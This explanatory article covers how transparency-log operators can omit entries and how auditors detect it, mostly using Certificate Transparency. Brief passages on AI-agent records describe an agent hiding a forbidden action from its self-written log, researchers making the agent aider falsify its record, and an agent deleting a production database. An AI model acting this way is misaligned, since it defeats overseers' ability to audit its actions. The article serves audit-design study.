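# How transparency log operators can leave entries out, and how omission is detected

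## What is a transparency log, and what can its operator leave out?

A transparency log is a public list of records that grows only at its end. One organisation, the operator, keeps the list and regularly signs a short cryptographic summary of it. Anyone who has kept an old summary can detect a later change or deletion. The best-known logs hold website certificates, the digital documents that browsers use to tell a bank's real site from an imitation. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by setting out an internet standard for logging signed statements from any supply chain. Several research groups also want to keep similar records of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to send emails, run commands or query databases on someone's behalf.

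*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) starts by assuming that readers are suspicious of the log's operator, who might benefit from leaving a record out, or from adding it and later removing it. The hash tree inside every transparency log makes a removal very hard to hide, but because of how the tree works, it does much less to expose records that were never added.

### A log with eight entries

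A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256), and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. Publishing the hash of a document therefore commits the publisher to that exact document. A log operator commits to a whole list by hashing in pairs, and the result is a Merkle tree. With eight entries it looks like this:

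```
                      R8
              /                \
          abcd                  efgh
         /    \                /    \
       ab      cd            ef      gh
      /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
     a    b  c    d        e    f  g    h
     |    |  |    |        |    |  |    |
     1    2  3    4        5    6  7    8
```

The letters a to h are the leaves, one hash per entry. The operator hashes a and b together to get ab, then ab and cd together to get abcd, and so on up to a single value, R8, the root hash. Two rules are enough to define all of it. They come from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for certificate logs. H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings of bytes:

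- leaf: a = H(0x00 ‖ entry 1)
- inner node: ab = H(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b)

The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off an inner node as an entry. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the operator splits the list at the largest power of two below that number, so six entries become a block of four and a block of two. The number of entries alone therefore determines the shape of the tree.

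The operator then signs the root hash together with the size of the list and the time. This signed statement is the tree head. If anyone changes one letter of entry 3, the hashes c, cd, abcd and R8 all change, and the signature no longer matches the list.

Suppose someone holds entry 3 and the tree head, and wants to check whether the entry is in the log without downloading the other seven. The operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: d, ab and efgh. The checker hashes entry 3 to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd to get abcd, and combines abcd with efgh. If the result equals R8, entry 3 is in the tree, because a different entry could produce R8 only if the operator had found two inputs with the same hash. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles. For a log of 100 million entries, it is about 27 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

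A consistency proof links two tree heads. Suppose a reader kept the tree head from when the log had six entries. Its root, R6, is the hash of abcd and ef. The log now has eight entries and root R8, and the operator sends the reader the hashes abcd, ef and gh. The reader recomputes R6 from abcd and ef, and R8 from all three hashes. Both calculations use the same two hashes for the first six entries, so those entries have not changed. If the operator had replaced entry 2 in the meantime, no single value of abcd would produce both roots.

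Both proofs show that something is present, but a tree of this kind has no short proof of absence, because its entries are in order of arrival and a missing one could have been anywhere. Hicks (2023) notes in *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency, that looking up a particular certificate takes a proof whose length is proportional to that of the list. To be sure that a record is not in the log, someone has to fetch all eight entries, recompute R8 from them and read each one.

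### Who does what in Certificate Transparency

Most knowledge about running such logs comes from Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that checks who controls a website and issues its certificate. Browsers trust many CAs, and a mistake or a crime at any one of them can give a valid certificate to someone who does not control the site. The logs let the site's owner find out about such a certificate, though they do not prevent it from being issued. For example, false certificates issued by the CA Symantec were found in the logs.

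The CA usually submits the certificate, though anyone may do so. Before issuing the certificate, the CA sends the operator a precertificate, which has the same contents but is designed so that browsers will not accept it. The operator checks that the chain of signatures ends at a CA on its list. It then returns a signed promise to include the entry within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay (MMD), which is usually 24 hours according to the Certificate Transparency project. The CA puts the promise into the finished certificate and delivers it.

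Logs give CAs a promise to include an entry, rather than proof of inclusion, because waiting for proof would delay certificates. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency*, a blog essay of December 2023, explains that if an operator signed one tree head a day and the CA had to wait for an inclusion proof, a new site would wait twelve hours on average for a certificate that now takes seconds. CAs would not have accepted that delay. But a promise is a weaker guarantee, since an operator can make one and never include the entry.

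The browser is the relying party, meaning that it acts on the record. According to Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* site, Chrome accepts certificates issued after 30 April 2018 only if they are logged. It now requires promises from two different logs if the certificate is valid for up to 180 days and from three if it is valid for longer, and at least two different operators must have signed them. Chrome does not load a site whose certificate lacks these promises.

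Two further parties watch the log. A monitor downloads every new entry and looks for certificates that its customers did not order. An auditor checks whether the operator kept its promises and whether each tree head extends the one before. One organisation can do both jobs, and in principle a browser could audit too. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) looked at the major browsers and found none that asks for an inclusion proof itself. They check the signature on the promise and go ahead without one.

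### The missing ninth entry

Suppose that a CA issues a ninth certificate, for a bank's website, to the wrong person, and that no record of it reaches the tree. The log still has eight entries and the root R8. The proof for entry 3 is still d, ab and efgh, and it still verifies, as does the proof that the eight-entry log extends the six-entry one. A monitor that downloads every entry in the log still computes R8.

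No gap appears later either, because the operator assigns an entry its position only when adding it. The next certificate to arrive, a legitimate one, becomes number nine. If its leaf hash is x, the new root is H(0x01 ‖ R8 ‖ x), and the consistency proof from eight entries to nine consists of the single hash x. If the operator had added the bank's certificate instead, the proof would have had the same form with a different leaf hash. The checks compare tree heads with one another and with the entries beneath them, but not with the certificates that CAs actually issued.

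This is the difference between integrity and completeness. A log has integrity if nobody can change or remove its entries without being detected. It is complete if it records every event it should. Financial auditors have long tested separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. People in computing often confuse the two properties by using "tamper-proof" for both, and *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) observes that most work on the records of AI agents has dealt only with alteration.

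*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao 2026), a chapter with several co-authors, gives a short proof of this point. The proof assumes that the party under audit writes its own log and may omit actions but never invents them. The eight-entry log then fits two possible histories. In one, an agent took eight actions, all of them permitted. In the other, it also took a ninth, forbidden action, which the log omits. The entries, signatures and tree heads are identical in both, so any rule based only on these must give the same verdict in both. Whether that verdict is "the agent obeyed" or "the agent disobeyed", it is wrong in one of the histories, so the only sound verdict is that the question is undecidable. Depositing the tree heads with an independent party does not help, because that party receives the same tree heads either way. The proof does not apply if somebody else keeps a record that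 the ninth action would have changed.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one. They then made the program falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the language model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified on all 28 records because a hash covers whatever the writer feeds into it. A public log would have accepted these files too.

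*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents that caught every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in its tests, with no false alarms. The paper explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The recorder protects the events that reach it, but it does not ensure that every event does. "Deletion" in the paper's results means removing an entry that was already in the record. The bank's missing certificate is not a deletion in this sense, so tests of this kind would not count it.

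### Four ways for an operator to omit a record

If the tree doesn't show that a record is missing, any evidence of the omission has to come from something the operator signed and someone kept a copy of.

The operator can refuse the record by rejecting the submission or never answering it. In either case it signs nothing, and the only trace is the submitter's own note of the attempt. Laurie and colleagues give operators considerable discretion to refuse. An operator may temporarily reject acceptable submissions, for example to protect itself against a flood of traffic, and may decide whether to accept certificates that have expired or contain encoding errors. A refusal alone therefore does not prove bad faith.

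An operator can delay a submission before or after signing a promise to include it. To the submitter, a delay before signing is a temporary refusal. After signing, the operator has until the maximum merge delay (MMD) expires to add the entry. If it misses that deadline, the evidence is the signed promise and a signed tree head from after the deadline that does not cover the entry.

In a broken promise, the operator never adds the promised entry. Here too the operator's own signatures contradict each other, and the contradiction is permanent, but only someone who holds the promise can see it. Treitz calls this the omission attack and points out that monitors searching a log for false certificates will miss it if they do not know that the promise exists.

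An operator withholds an entry when it signs a tree head that covers the entry but does not show the text to some or all readers. In the eight-entry log, the inclusion proof for entry 6 is e, gh and abcd, where e is the hash of entry 5. The operator could hand out that proof for years, and it would verify every time, without letting anyone read entry 5. A reader would then have a signed count of eight entries but only seven texts. The reader would have no signed evidence that the operator failed to answer a request for the missing text, though Laurie and colleagues tell monitors to treat entries that stay unavailable for an extended period as misbehaviour. An operator can go further and show different readers different trees, which is called a split view.

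An operator may leave out an entry to protect a favoured client, such as a CA that issued a certificate to the wrong person. The operator of a log of AI agents' actions may want to hide an embarrassing action. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a production database.

### When the submitter leaves it out

An honest operator cannot include an entry it never receives. In Certificate Transparency, a CA can hide a certificate by not submitting it to a log. Chrome defends against this by rejecting certificates that carry no promises of inclusion from logs, a check that does not involve the tree. The certificate still works in software that does not require these promises, but the CA risks someone finding it and submitting it to a log. Few other kinds of record have a relying party that rejects records missing from the log.

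A submitter can also leave things out without having a motive. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call (a command the model wants carried out) per reply. When a model sends several at once, the program rejects the reply, prompts the model again, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 ordinary runs, Dai and colleagues found such gaps, or similar ones caused by rejected arguments, in 19. The records of those 19 runs all look complete. If SWE-agent's users submitted them to a public log, the tool calls would be missing even if the log's operator left nothing out.

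The hardest case is when the submitter and the operator work together. The CA issues a false certificate, and the operator signs the promise but never adds the entry. The browser accepts the certificate because it checks only the promise, and the site's owner finds nothing in the log. Educated Guesswork points out that under Chrome's current rule the CA needs two operators, which makes this harder but still possible. Treitz examined such collusion with Tamarin, a program that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks. The evidence always identified the guilty CA when the monitor and the logs were honest. With a corrupt log, Tamarin found a case in which the browser accepts the false certificate, the honest monitor fetches the log and does not find it, and no one is blamed.

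Here neither the submitter nor the operator has a reason to complain, unlike a submitter whose record was refused. The signed promise that would expose them both is in the false certificate, which they need to show only to the people they mean to deceive.

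## What does a signed promise prove, and when is an entry late?

By itself, the promise inside a false certificate proves only that the operator accepted the certificate at a stated time. To prove an omission, someone who holds the promise must wait until the deadline passes, then show that the entry is not in the tree. People who run and check logs have argued for years about what the operator must do by that deadline.

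### What the operator signs

Promises save CAs from waiting for the next batch of entries, and they also made logging easy to introduce. Educated Guesswork points out that the CA handles the promises itself, so the site's owner can use the certificate without knowing that logs exist.

The promise is called a signed certificate timestamp, or SCT. Laurie and colleagues define it as four fields: the log's identifier, the time in milliseconds, any extensions, and a signature. The signature covers the certificate's text, which is not included in the SCT, and a hash of the issuing CA's public key, so a promise fits only one certificate from one CA. To check it, a browser removes the promises from the certificate it received (the CA could add them only after getting them) and uses the result to rebuild the text that the operator signed.

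The log entry contains the same data that the promise's signature covers, including the time. Anyone who holds a certificate and its promise can therefore calculate the leaf hash of the entry that the operator must add. An auditor can search the tree for that 32-byte hash instead of reading certificates. An operator that signs two promises with different times for the same certificate must add two entries.

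After signing the promise, the operator has to give the entry a position, calculate the new root and sign that root, all within the maximum merge delay (MMD). Each operator fixes its MMD before opening its log. Laurie and colleagues set no upper limit on the MMD, but Chrome does, and its limit is 24 hours for logs of the older kind, according to Educated Guesswork.

### Proof of a broken promise

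Take a log with an MMD of 24 hours and some invented times:

1. On Monday at 10:00 the operator signs a promise for a certificate in the name of a bank.
2. On Tuesday at 10:00 the time for adding the entry runs out.
3. On Tuesday at 10:30 the operator signs a tree head that covers 5,000,000 entries.

An auditor who has the certificate calculates the leaf hash and asks the operator for an inclusion proof under Tuesday's tree head. If the entry is in the tree, the operator can send about 23 hashes that combine with the leaf hash to give the signed root. It can't do this if the entry is missing. In that case, the auditor has two statements signed with the same key: a promise to add the entry by Tuesday at 10:00 and a commitment to a later list that lacks it. The operator is responsible for the contradiction unless someone has stolen its key.

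A tree head dated Tuesday at 09:30 would not prove that the entry was late, because the operator still had half an hour to add it. Getting one with a late enough date can take a while, because Laurie and colleagues allow an operator to answer a request with any tree head no older than the MMD. At 10:30 on Tuesday, it may hand over one from Monday at 10:45. The operator does not have to hand over a tree head that covers the entry until Wednesday at 10:00. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a criminal could therefore use a false certificate for up to twice the MMD before anyone could audit it.

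A browser that receives a promise dated ten minutes ago cannot tell whether the log operator will keep it. Educated Guesswork notes that a CA working with dishonest operators can always make a false certificate look new. The browser can accept the certificate and check later, but by then its user may have typed a password into the wrong site.

An operator may also add the entry late. Suppose the operator in the example adds it at 15:00 on Tuesday, as number 5,000,120. An auditor who asks on Wednesday gets a valid inclusion proof and sees nothing wrong. But someone who kept the tree head from Tuesday at 10:30 can prove the delay without searching the log, because that tree head covers only the first 5,000,000 entries.

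*TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations* (Ayer, 2025) contains a real proof of this kind. Andrew Ayer, who develops SSLMate's certificate monitor, found entry number 115,911,249 in one of TrustAsia's logs, timestamped 05:02 on 13 July 2025. A tree head that TrustAsia signed almost 44 hours later, at 00:58 on 15 July, covered only 115,908,250 entries, so the entry was still not in the tree. The same comparison in a second log showed an entry still missing after almost 32 hours. TrustAsia confirmed the delays and traced them to a database that could not keep up with a surge of submissions.

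Ayer's message contained no signed promise. He took the time of acceptance from the entry itself and assumed that a promise with the same time existed. Nobody objected to this in 2025, but an operator did in another case a year later.

### Why absence is harder to prove

In the invented example, the auditor asked for an inclusion proof and did not get one. This may convince the auditor, but it is weak evidence for anyone else, because a log's error messages are unsigned and an overloaded server may return the same message as a dishonest operator.

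Proving conclusively that an entry is missing requires the whole list, as it did with the eight-entry log, but an auditor who knows the missing leaf hash needs only the hashes, not the texts. At 32 bytes each, 5,000,000 hashes take up 160 megabytes and 100 million take up 3.2 gigabytes. An organisation that keeps a full copy of the log can easily handle this much data, but a phone that has just opened a web page cannot.

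Proving that an entry is missing from a log would be easier if the log were sorted. You can show that a word is not in a dictionary by pointing to the two neighbouring words it would fall between. Each log entry has a time, so the same method would work for a log if the operator numbered the entries strictly by time.

Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues (2017), in *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*, built a proof of omission on this idea. Suppose that the missing promise has a time of 10:00:00.500. In the log, entry 4,000,017 has a time of 10:00:00.300 and entry 4,000,018 has a time of 10:00:00.900. The promised entry would have to stand between them, and there is no number between 4,000,017 and 4,000,018. If x and z are the two log entries, y is the promise, I is an entry's number and T is a time, the proof consists of two facts:

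- I_z = I_x + 1
- T_x < T_y < T_z

The size of this proof does not depend on the size of the log.

The paper's main purpose was to protect privacy. A browser that finds a broken promise should report it, perhaps to the company that makes the browser, but the promise would reveal which site its user visited. Even the times of the two neighbouring entries would help identify the site, because the company could visit a site it suspected and check whether the time in that site's promise fell between them.

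The browser therefore sends only commitments, each of which fixes a number without revealing it. The scheme uses a kind of commitment that lets the company do arithmetic on the hidden numbers, so the company can calculate commitments to T_y − T_x and T_z − T_y. The browser then gives a zero-knowledge proof that both differences are positive and that I_x + 1 equals I_z, which shows the company that these statements are true and reveals nothing else.

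A browser could cheat by sealing invented values, so the operator has to sign the real ones in advance. For each entry x with hash H(x), time T_x and number I_x, the operator adds signatures on H(x), T_x + H(x) and I_x + H(x). Adding the hash ties the time and the number to the same entry. A cheating browser could combine the time of one entry with the number of another only if it found two entries with almost equal hashes, which nobody should be able to do.

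The paper estimates that a proof takes up 333 kilobytes and that a laptop needs about five seconds to make one and a little over two to check it. Nearly all of this size and time comes from verifying seven signatures under commitments. The estimate is based on measuring one such verification and multiplying by seven.

The proof's weak point is that it depends on entries being in strict order of time. Operators of ordinary logs may sign promises first and number the waiting entries later in any order, and Laurie and colleagues explicitly do not require entries to be in order of time. In *Oak 2022*, an incident report on a certificate log, Gable (2022) reports that, in normal operation, the times of neighbouring entries generally rose and were within a few seconds of each other. But a single entry out of order can make the proof wrong. If the entry with the time 10:00:00.500 were in the log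 as number 4,000,025, the two facts above would still hold, and the browser would wrongly conclude that the entry had been omitted. Eskandarian and colleagues therefore want monitors to enforce the order. Their proof also requires every time to be unique, which is awkward for a log that runs on several servers.

An operator could resist by placing a dummy entry on each side of the gap and refusing to serve the dummies, which would leave the browser without neighbours to use. Monitors downloading the log would also fail to get the dummies, provided that the operator could not tell a monitor's request from an auditor's.

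The privacy also has a drawback, because a company that learns only that some entry is missing cannot investigate which one it is or warn anybody about it. In a variant of the protocol, the browser reveals the hash of the missing promise, so other browsers can reject that certificate without the company learning which site it belongs to.

### Signed, published or served?

All these proofs depend on agreement about what the operator must do before the MMD runs out, and in spring 2018 it became clear that there was no such agreement. DigiCert, a CA that also runs logs, had signed and published tree heads that covered every entry in its Yeti2018 log in time, but some monitors could not download the entries for more than 24 hours. DigiCert's Jeremy Rowley said that requests to download the tree had jumped from about 10 an hour to 600,000.

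Kat Joyce (2018), in *Maximum Merge Delay*, put the question to the mailing list where browser makers and log operators discuss policy. Joyce, who worked on Google's monitoring of logs, took it as given that the operator must sign a tree head covering the entry within the MMD. She argued that it must also publish that tree head in time, and showed with a timeline what would otherwise be allowed under an MMD of 24 hours:

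- 0:00: the operator signs a promise.
- 23:59: it signs a tree head that covers the entry, but does not publish it.
- 47:58: it publishes the tree head.

The operator has signed in time, and the tree head is just under 24 hours old when it appears, so it also meets the rule on tree head age. Yet for almost 48 hours, nobody outside can see that the entry is in the log. Joyce added that if only the signature counted, an operator could sign a backdated tree head after a long outage.

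Ryan Hurst preferred to keep the MMD as a measure of the log's internal state and to measure availability separately, though he too found 48 hours unacceptable. A stricter rule would also require the operator to serve the entry itself within the MMD. The argument for this is that the MMD exists to limit how long a false certificate can work unnoticed, and a bank cannot learn about such a certificate from a root hash. Joyce saw the appeal of this rule but noted that if an operator serves an entry for a few minutes and its server then fails before anyone has fetched the entry, it is hard to say whether the entry was late or the log was merely offline.

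In the same discussion, Ayer proposed counting an outage whenever a certificate submitted more than one MMD ago was not available for download, whether the operator had failed to add it or the server was down. He reasoned that monitors learn of the certificate late in either case. The outage would count against the 99% uptime that Chrome required. Over three months, 1% is about 22 hours, so adding a single entry ten hours late would use almost half the allowance. His rule would also let an operator survive a mistake that it could repair. It would not excuse late publication, because nobody can verify that the entry is in the log until the tree head appears.

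How lateness is defined affects how much an outsider can prove. The signed dates on the promise and on a tree head that includes the entry show whether, by the operator's own account, it signed that tree head within the limit. No signature records when the operator published a tree head or answered a request for an entry, so a complaint about either depends on what monitors observed at the time. For Yeti2018, some monitors saw an outage of more than a day while others did not.

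The rules never fully settled the matter. Laurie and colleagues' version 2.0 replaced the specification Joyce was reading. They require only the signature within the MMD, which is why they accept an exposure of twice that length. But Chrome's logs do not follow version 2.0. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires them to conform either to the earlier specification or to a newer one, static-ct-api. Joyce thought Chrome had deliberately kept its policy vague so that its staff could judge each incident on its merits.

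### Entry times without a promise

In May 2026 Ayer found entries in another log whose timestamps implied that the operator had missed its deadline. The log was still waiting for Chrome's approval. The operator answered that it had never returned promises for those entries. Chrome's policy sets a deadline only for certificates that have received a promise, so if that is true, the operator broke no rule.

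Ayer (2026) replied in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* that nobody should have to take an operator's word for this. The specification describes the time in each log entry as the time of a corresponding promise. Ayer argued that an operator who signs a tree head over the entry also asserts that the promise exists.

Philippe Boneff of Google disagreed. The log was of a type that adds each entry before signing the promise, so anyone who sees a promise can already find the entry. He suggested that a missing entry in such a log is an availability problem, not a violation of the MMD in the original sense. He accepted that an operator who signs a tree head over a given number of entries asserts that it can issue promises for all of them, but not that it asserts anything similar about their times.

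As Boneff understood the evidence, entry 58,472,862 came directly after entry 58,472,861, but its timestamp was earlier by more than the MMD. If both timestamps are right, the operator received entry 58,472,862 more than one MMD before entry 58,472,861 but added it to the tree second. This argument doesn't require an old tree head, because the neighbouring entry's timestamp takes its place.

The argument fails if the time of entry 58,472,861 is wrong, which is possible. In the incident that Gable reported, a database migration had left a log serving a few entries with times that were days or weeks too late. But the operator chose the times of both entries and signed a tree head over them, so an auditor can prove, without seeing a promise, that it either added an entry late or recorded a false time.

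Ayer's second and more important reason concerned backdating. When Chrome loses confidence in a CA, it can keep accepting the CA's older certificates and reject the newer ones. It tells them apart by the earliest time in each certificate's promises. The CA could get around this if a log operator signed a promise today with a date from last year. If the operator then included the entry, Ayer's checks of entry times would find its old date among this year's entries.

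Ayer wrote that if auditors had to produce the promise itself, they would probably never obtain it, because the operator could give ordinary submitters a different one. Comparing the entry with those in other logs might also expose the backdating, but this is harder and leaves more room for dispute.

Ayer did not want Chrome to reject the log. The violation had been short, and the operator had already made changes to prevent another. If the operator really returned no promises, no browser relied on one, and Boneff is right that nobody was left holding a promise without an entry. But outsiders can't check whether an operator returned promises, and they can check its entry times, so Ayer's rule is safer for auditing. His rule works only if the operator eventually puts the entry into the tree. If the entry never appears, there is no entry time to check, and only the promise can prove the omission.

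### Adding the entry before signing

The type of log that Boneff described dates from March 2024, when Valsorda announced Sunlight, a design developed with Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA (*The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, 2024). A Sunlight log holds incoming submissions for up to a second, adds them to the tree together and only then returns the promises. A submission takes about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 at most. This speed largely removes the original objection to waiting for inclusion, which was that it would take hours.

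Let's Encrypt had practical reasons for the change. Its *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* (2024) mentions several incidents and near misses in which a log stopped working while it still owed entries. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) reports that Let's Encrypt had logged all its own certificates, which made up more than half of all publicly trusted ones, in its Sunlight logs. A single server had handled the submissions for each log. Browsers did not yet trust these logs, so the trial tested speed and reliability without any certificate depending on the result.

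Each promise from a Sunlight log also includes the entry's position, which makes absence much easier to prove. Suppose the promised position is 5,000,120. The auditor asks for the entry at that position and an inclusion proof for it. If a different entry is there, about 23 hashes and two signatures prove that the promise was false, and nobody has to collect 160 megabytes of leaf hashes. An operator can still refuse to show what is at that position, which is a form of withholding.

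The Sunlight interface became the static-ct-api specification, and Sunlight's website lists it as allowed under the log policies of the major browsers. Chrome at first planned to require an MMD of 10 seconds or less for these logs. Adit Sachde objected that this would raise costs, and suggested 60 seconds instead. Monitors download entries from these logs in files of 256, but a log that received 15 certificates a second would collect only 150 in 10 seconds. It would have to keep publishing partly filled files, which monitors would download and then download again when they were full.

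Joe DeBlasio, answering for Chrome's team in *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs* (2024), wrote that a short MMD limits how many entries can be lost if a log suddenly stops publishing tree heads. For Sachde's log, the limit would be 900 entries with an MMD of one minute and about 1.3 million with an MMD of 24 hours. Chrome chose one minute.

Luke Valenta then asked why the limit was not zero, given that each promise must contain the entry's position. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, explained that an operator could reserve a position, sign the promise and publish the tree slightly later. Copies of the log's files also take time to spread across the internet. A static-ct-api log may therefore sign a promise before including the entry, although Sunlight includes the entry first. DeBlasio added that Chrome expects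 entries to be retrievable almost in real time, which for these logs comes close to the strictest view from 2018. The loophole in Joyce's timeline would now last less than two minutes.

These logs have not yet replaced the older ones. DeBlasio said in 2025 that Chrome would accept new logs of the older kind until at least the end of 2026, and those may still take 24 hours to add an entry.

### Certificates that contain their own proof

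Merkle Tree Certificates eliminate the separate promise. They are mainly meant to prepare for quantum computers, which could break the signatures that websites use today. The replacement signatures are much larger, and an ordinary certificate comes with several of them. Google (2026) has no immediate plan for Chrome to accept traditional certificates with the new signatures, and is developing Merkle Tree Certificates with partners instead.

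A Merkle Tree Certificate consists of an inclusion proof and signatures on the tree. The issuer has to add the entry to the tree before it can produce the inclusion proof. The browser then checks that the entry leads to the signed root. ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, says such a certificate "cannot exist outside the Merkle tree". To save space, the draft standard at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, lets up-to-date browsers accept older certificates without signatures.

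This stops an operator from colluding by signing a promise for a false certificate and never adding the entry, because the browser would reject a certificate without a valid proof. The operator could still, in principle, build a tree that only the victim sees, or publish the root and withhold the entry, so somebody has to check that everyone can see the same tree and read what is in it.

Deployment of Merkle Tree Certificates was still at an early stage in 2026. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, was testing them with Chrome on real traffic, with ordinary certificates as a backup. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Chrome plans to have log operators start issuing public ones in early 2027 and to add a separate list of issuers in the third quarter. SecurityBrief adds that only operators with a usable log in Chrome before February 2026 may take part in the first step.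 ISRG was aiming for a test service in late 2026 and a production service in 2027.

Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale*, from June 2026, lists a finished standard, browser makers' requirements for issuers, and support in much of the software as missing. Until these are all in place, browsers will keep relying on signed promises for ordinary certificates.

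### What a refused submitter is left with

None of these designs gives a submitter any evidence of a refusal, and some turn other failures into refusals. When a log of the older kind falls behind, its operator may continue to sign promises, each of which becomes evidence if the entry is late, whereas a submitter to a Sunlight log that has fallen behind waits and receives nothing. TrustAsia chose a similar outcome after its delays in July 2025, announcing in the incident report that followed Ayer's message that its logs would automatically stop accepting submissions once the backlog reached a set size.

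This is an improvement for website owners. A CA that gets no promise from one log has to get one from another before Chrome will accept its certificate, so the certificate does not come into use unrecorded. Ben Laurie, a co-inventor of Certificate Transparency, worried that Sunlight's reliance on a single server would make logs less available, and thought that certificates should probably carry promises from more logs. Valsorda replied that this was unnecessary, since CAs could submit to other logs as long as there were enough. Both were thinking of breakdowns, but an operator may also choose not to respond in order to keep a particular record out, and the submitter cannot distinguish this from a breakdown.

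Chrome's rules do not help such a submitter either. Google forbids operators to sign a promise for anything they reject, so even an operator that follows the policy leaves no signed record of a refusal. With Merkle Tree Certificates, the applicant would at least notice a refusal, because there would be no certificate, but would still have nothing signed by the operator.

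## Who checks that promises are kept, and how likely are they to notice a missing entry?

A CA could check the promises in the certificates it issues, and a website's owner could check those in the certificates on its own servers. Neither check would expose a CA that colludes with log operators, but the victims' browsers receive the false certificate and the promises inside it. In *SCT Auditing in Certificate Transparency*, a survey of ways to check promises, Meiklejohn, DeBlasio, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) point out that only browsers reliably encounter the promises in actual use.

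A browser could request an inclusion proof from the log, but the request would have to contain the leaf hash, which identifies the certificate and therefore the website. Over time, the log's operator would collect the browsing history of everyone whose browser made these requests. The browser could avoid them by keeping its own copy of the logs, but the active logs held 5.8 billion certificates when Meiklejohn and colleagues counted them, and the hashes alone would fill 185.6 gigabytes.

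### Which browsers check

Treitz found that no major browser queries a log directly. Chrome partly avoids the privacy problem by checking with Google, which keeps copies of the logs, whether it knows of a promise. Chrome does this only for a small sample of certificates and on some devices. In Chromium, the open-source code from which Google builds Chrome, auditing is on by default for Google's own versions, except on Android. It is off by default for other companies that build browsers from the code, because they would need their own servers and their own policy on collecting data.

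Heimberger's 2024 talk *SCT Auditing* described practice elsewhere as ranging from auditing through intermediaries to no auditing at all. Cloudflare's *Private SCT Auditing, Revisted* (2024) says audits by browsers are rare in practice.

Chrome's auditing began with users who had agreed to share extra data with Google. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a plan to include everyone who had not switched off Safe Browsing, the feature that warns of dangerous sites. Auditing also allowed Chrome to drop, from April 2022, its requirement that every certificate carry a promise from a log run by Google, as Ristić (2022) reported in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*. Under that requirement, two outside operators could not have hidden a certificate from Chrome's users without Google's help.

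### How Chrome audits a promise

Chrome's auditing depends on the user's Safe Browsing setting. DeBlasio described three cases in October 2023 in the discussion *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022). With Safe Browsing off, Chrome audits nothing. With enhanced protection on, it sends Google a sample of the certificates it sees, along with their promises and the names of the sites, and Google looks for the entries. With the standard setting, Chrome first makes a lookup that reveals less. Chromium disables auditing in Incognito windows.

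For users with the standard setting, Chromium's current code works as follows:

1. Chrome checks the certificate and its promises as usual. It goes on to audit only promises with valid signatures from logs it knows.
2. It picks one of the certificate's promises at random and calculates the leaf hash of the entry that ought to exist.
3. It stops if the hash is on a list of popular promises that Google sends to every copy of Chrome.
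4. It draws a random number and continues in 1 case out of 10,000.
5. It waits until the MMD has passed since the time in the promise, then another hour for Google to copy the log, then a random delay of up to one more hour.
6. It sends Google the first 20 bits of the 256-bit hash. Google answers with the rest of every hash it knows that starts with the same 20 bits.
7. If the browser finds its own hash in the answer, the audit is over. If the hash is missing although Google's copy of the log extends past the time of the promise, the browser sends a full report with the certificate, the promises and the name of the site.

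The public design document gave the sampling rate as 1 in 1,000, which didn't match the code. Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, asked the Chrome team which figure was right. Chris Thompson answered that the code was authoritative and that Google had never used its ability to override the rate. He also said that the popular list, which Google compiles from the uploads of users who opted in, contains 1,024 promises.

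A browser may send only three full reports in its lifetime. The limit protects users from Google, which could obtain a report by having its server falsely answer that it has no record of a promise. Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that the lookup hides the site only if the server answers honestly, and that the cap limits a dishonest server to collecting three certificates per browser. Thompson told Lehmkuhl that lookups have no cap. In Chromium's current code, however, a browser that has used up its three reports also stops making lookups.

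When DeBlasio announced the plan, its draft compared only 12 bytes of each hash. Tom Ritter objected that a dishonest operator could generate promises until the shortened hash of one matched that of a logged entry. The browser would then find a match and stop. The current code compares all 32 bytes. Ritter also asked why a browser should give up after a server error, since an attacker might be causing it. Chrome now retries up to 15 times, with five attempts in the first half hour and the rest over about five days. An attacker who controls the victim's connection for longer than that can still prevent the report.

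These lookups will usually miss short delays because of the waiting time in step 5. If an operator adds an entry 40 minutes late, Google's copy will probably contain it before any browser looks it up.

### The chance of an audit

Suppose that a CA and two log operators have produced a false certificate, and that neither operator adds the entry. Call it an exposure when a browser receives the certificate for the first time. Let p be the probability that an exposure leads to an audit, and n the number of exposures. A single exposure escapes with probability 1 − p. If the exposures are independent, all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one leads to an audit is

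P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With Chrome's rate of p = 1/10,000, the formula gives:

| Independent exposures | Chance of at least one audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 6,931 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

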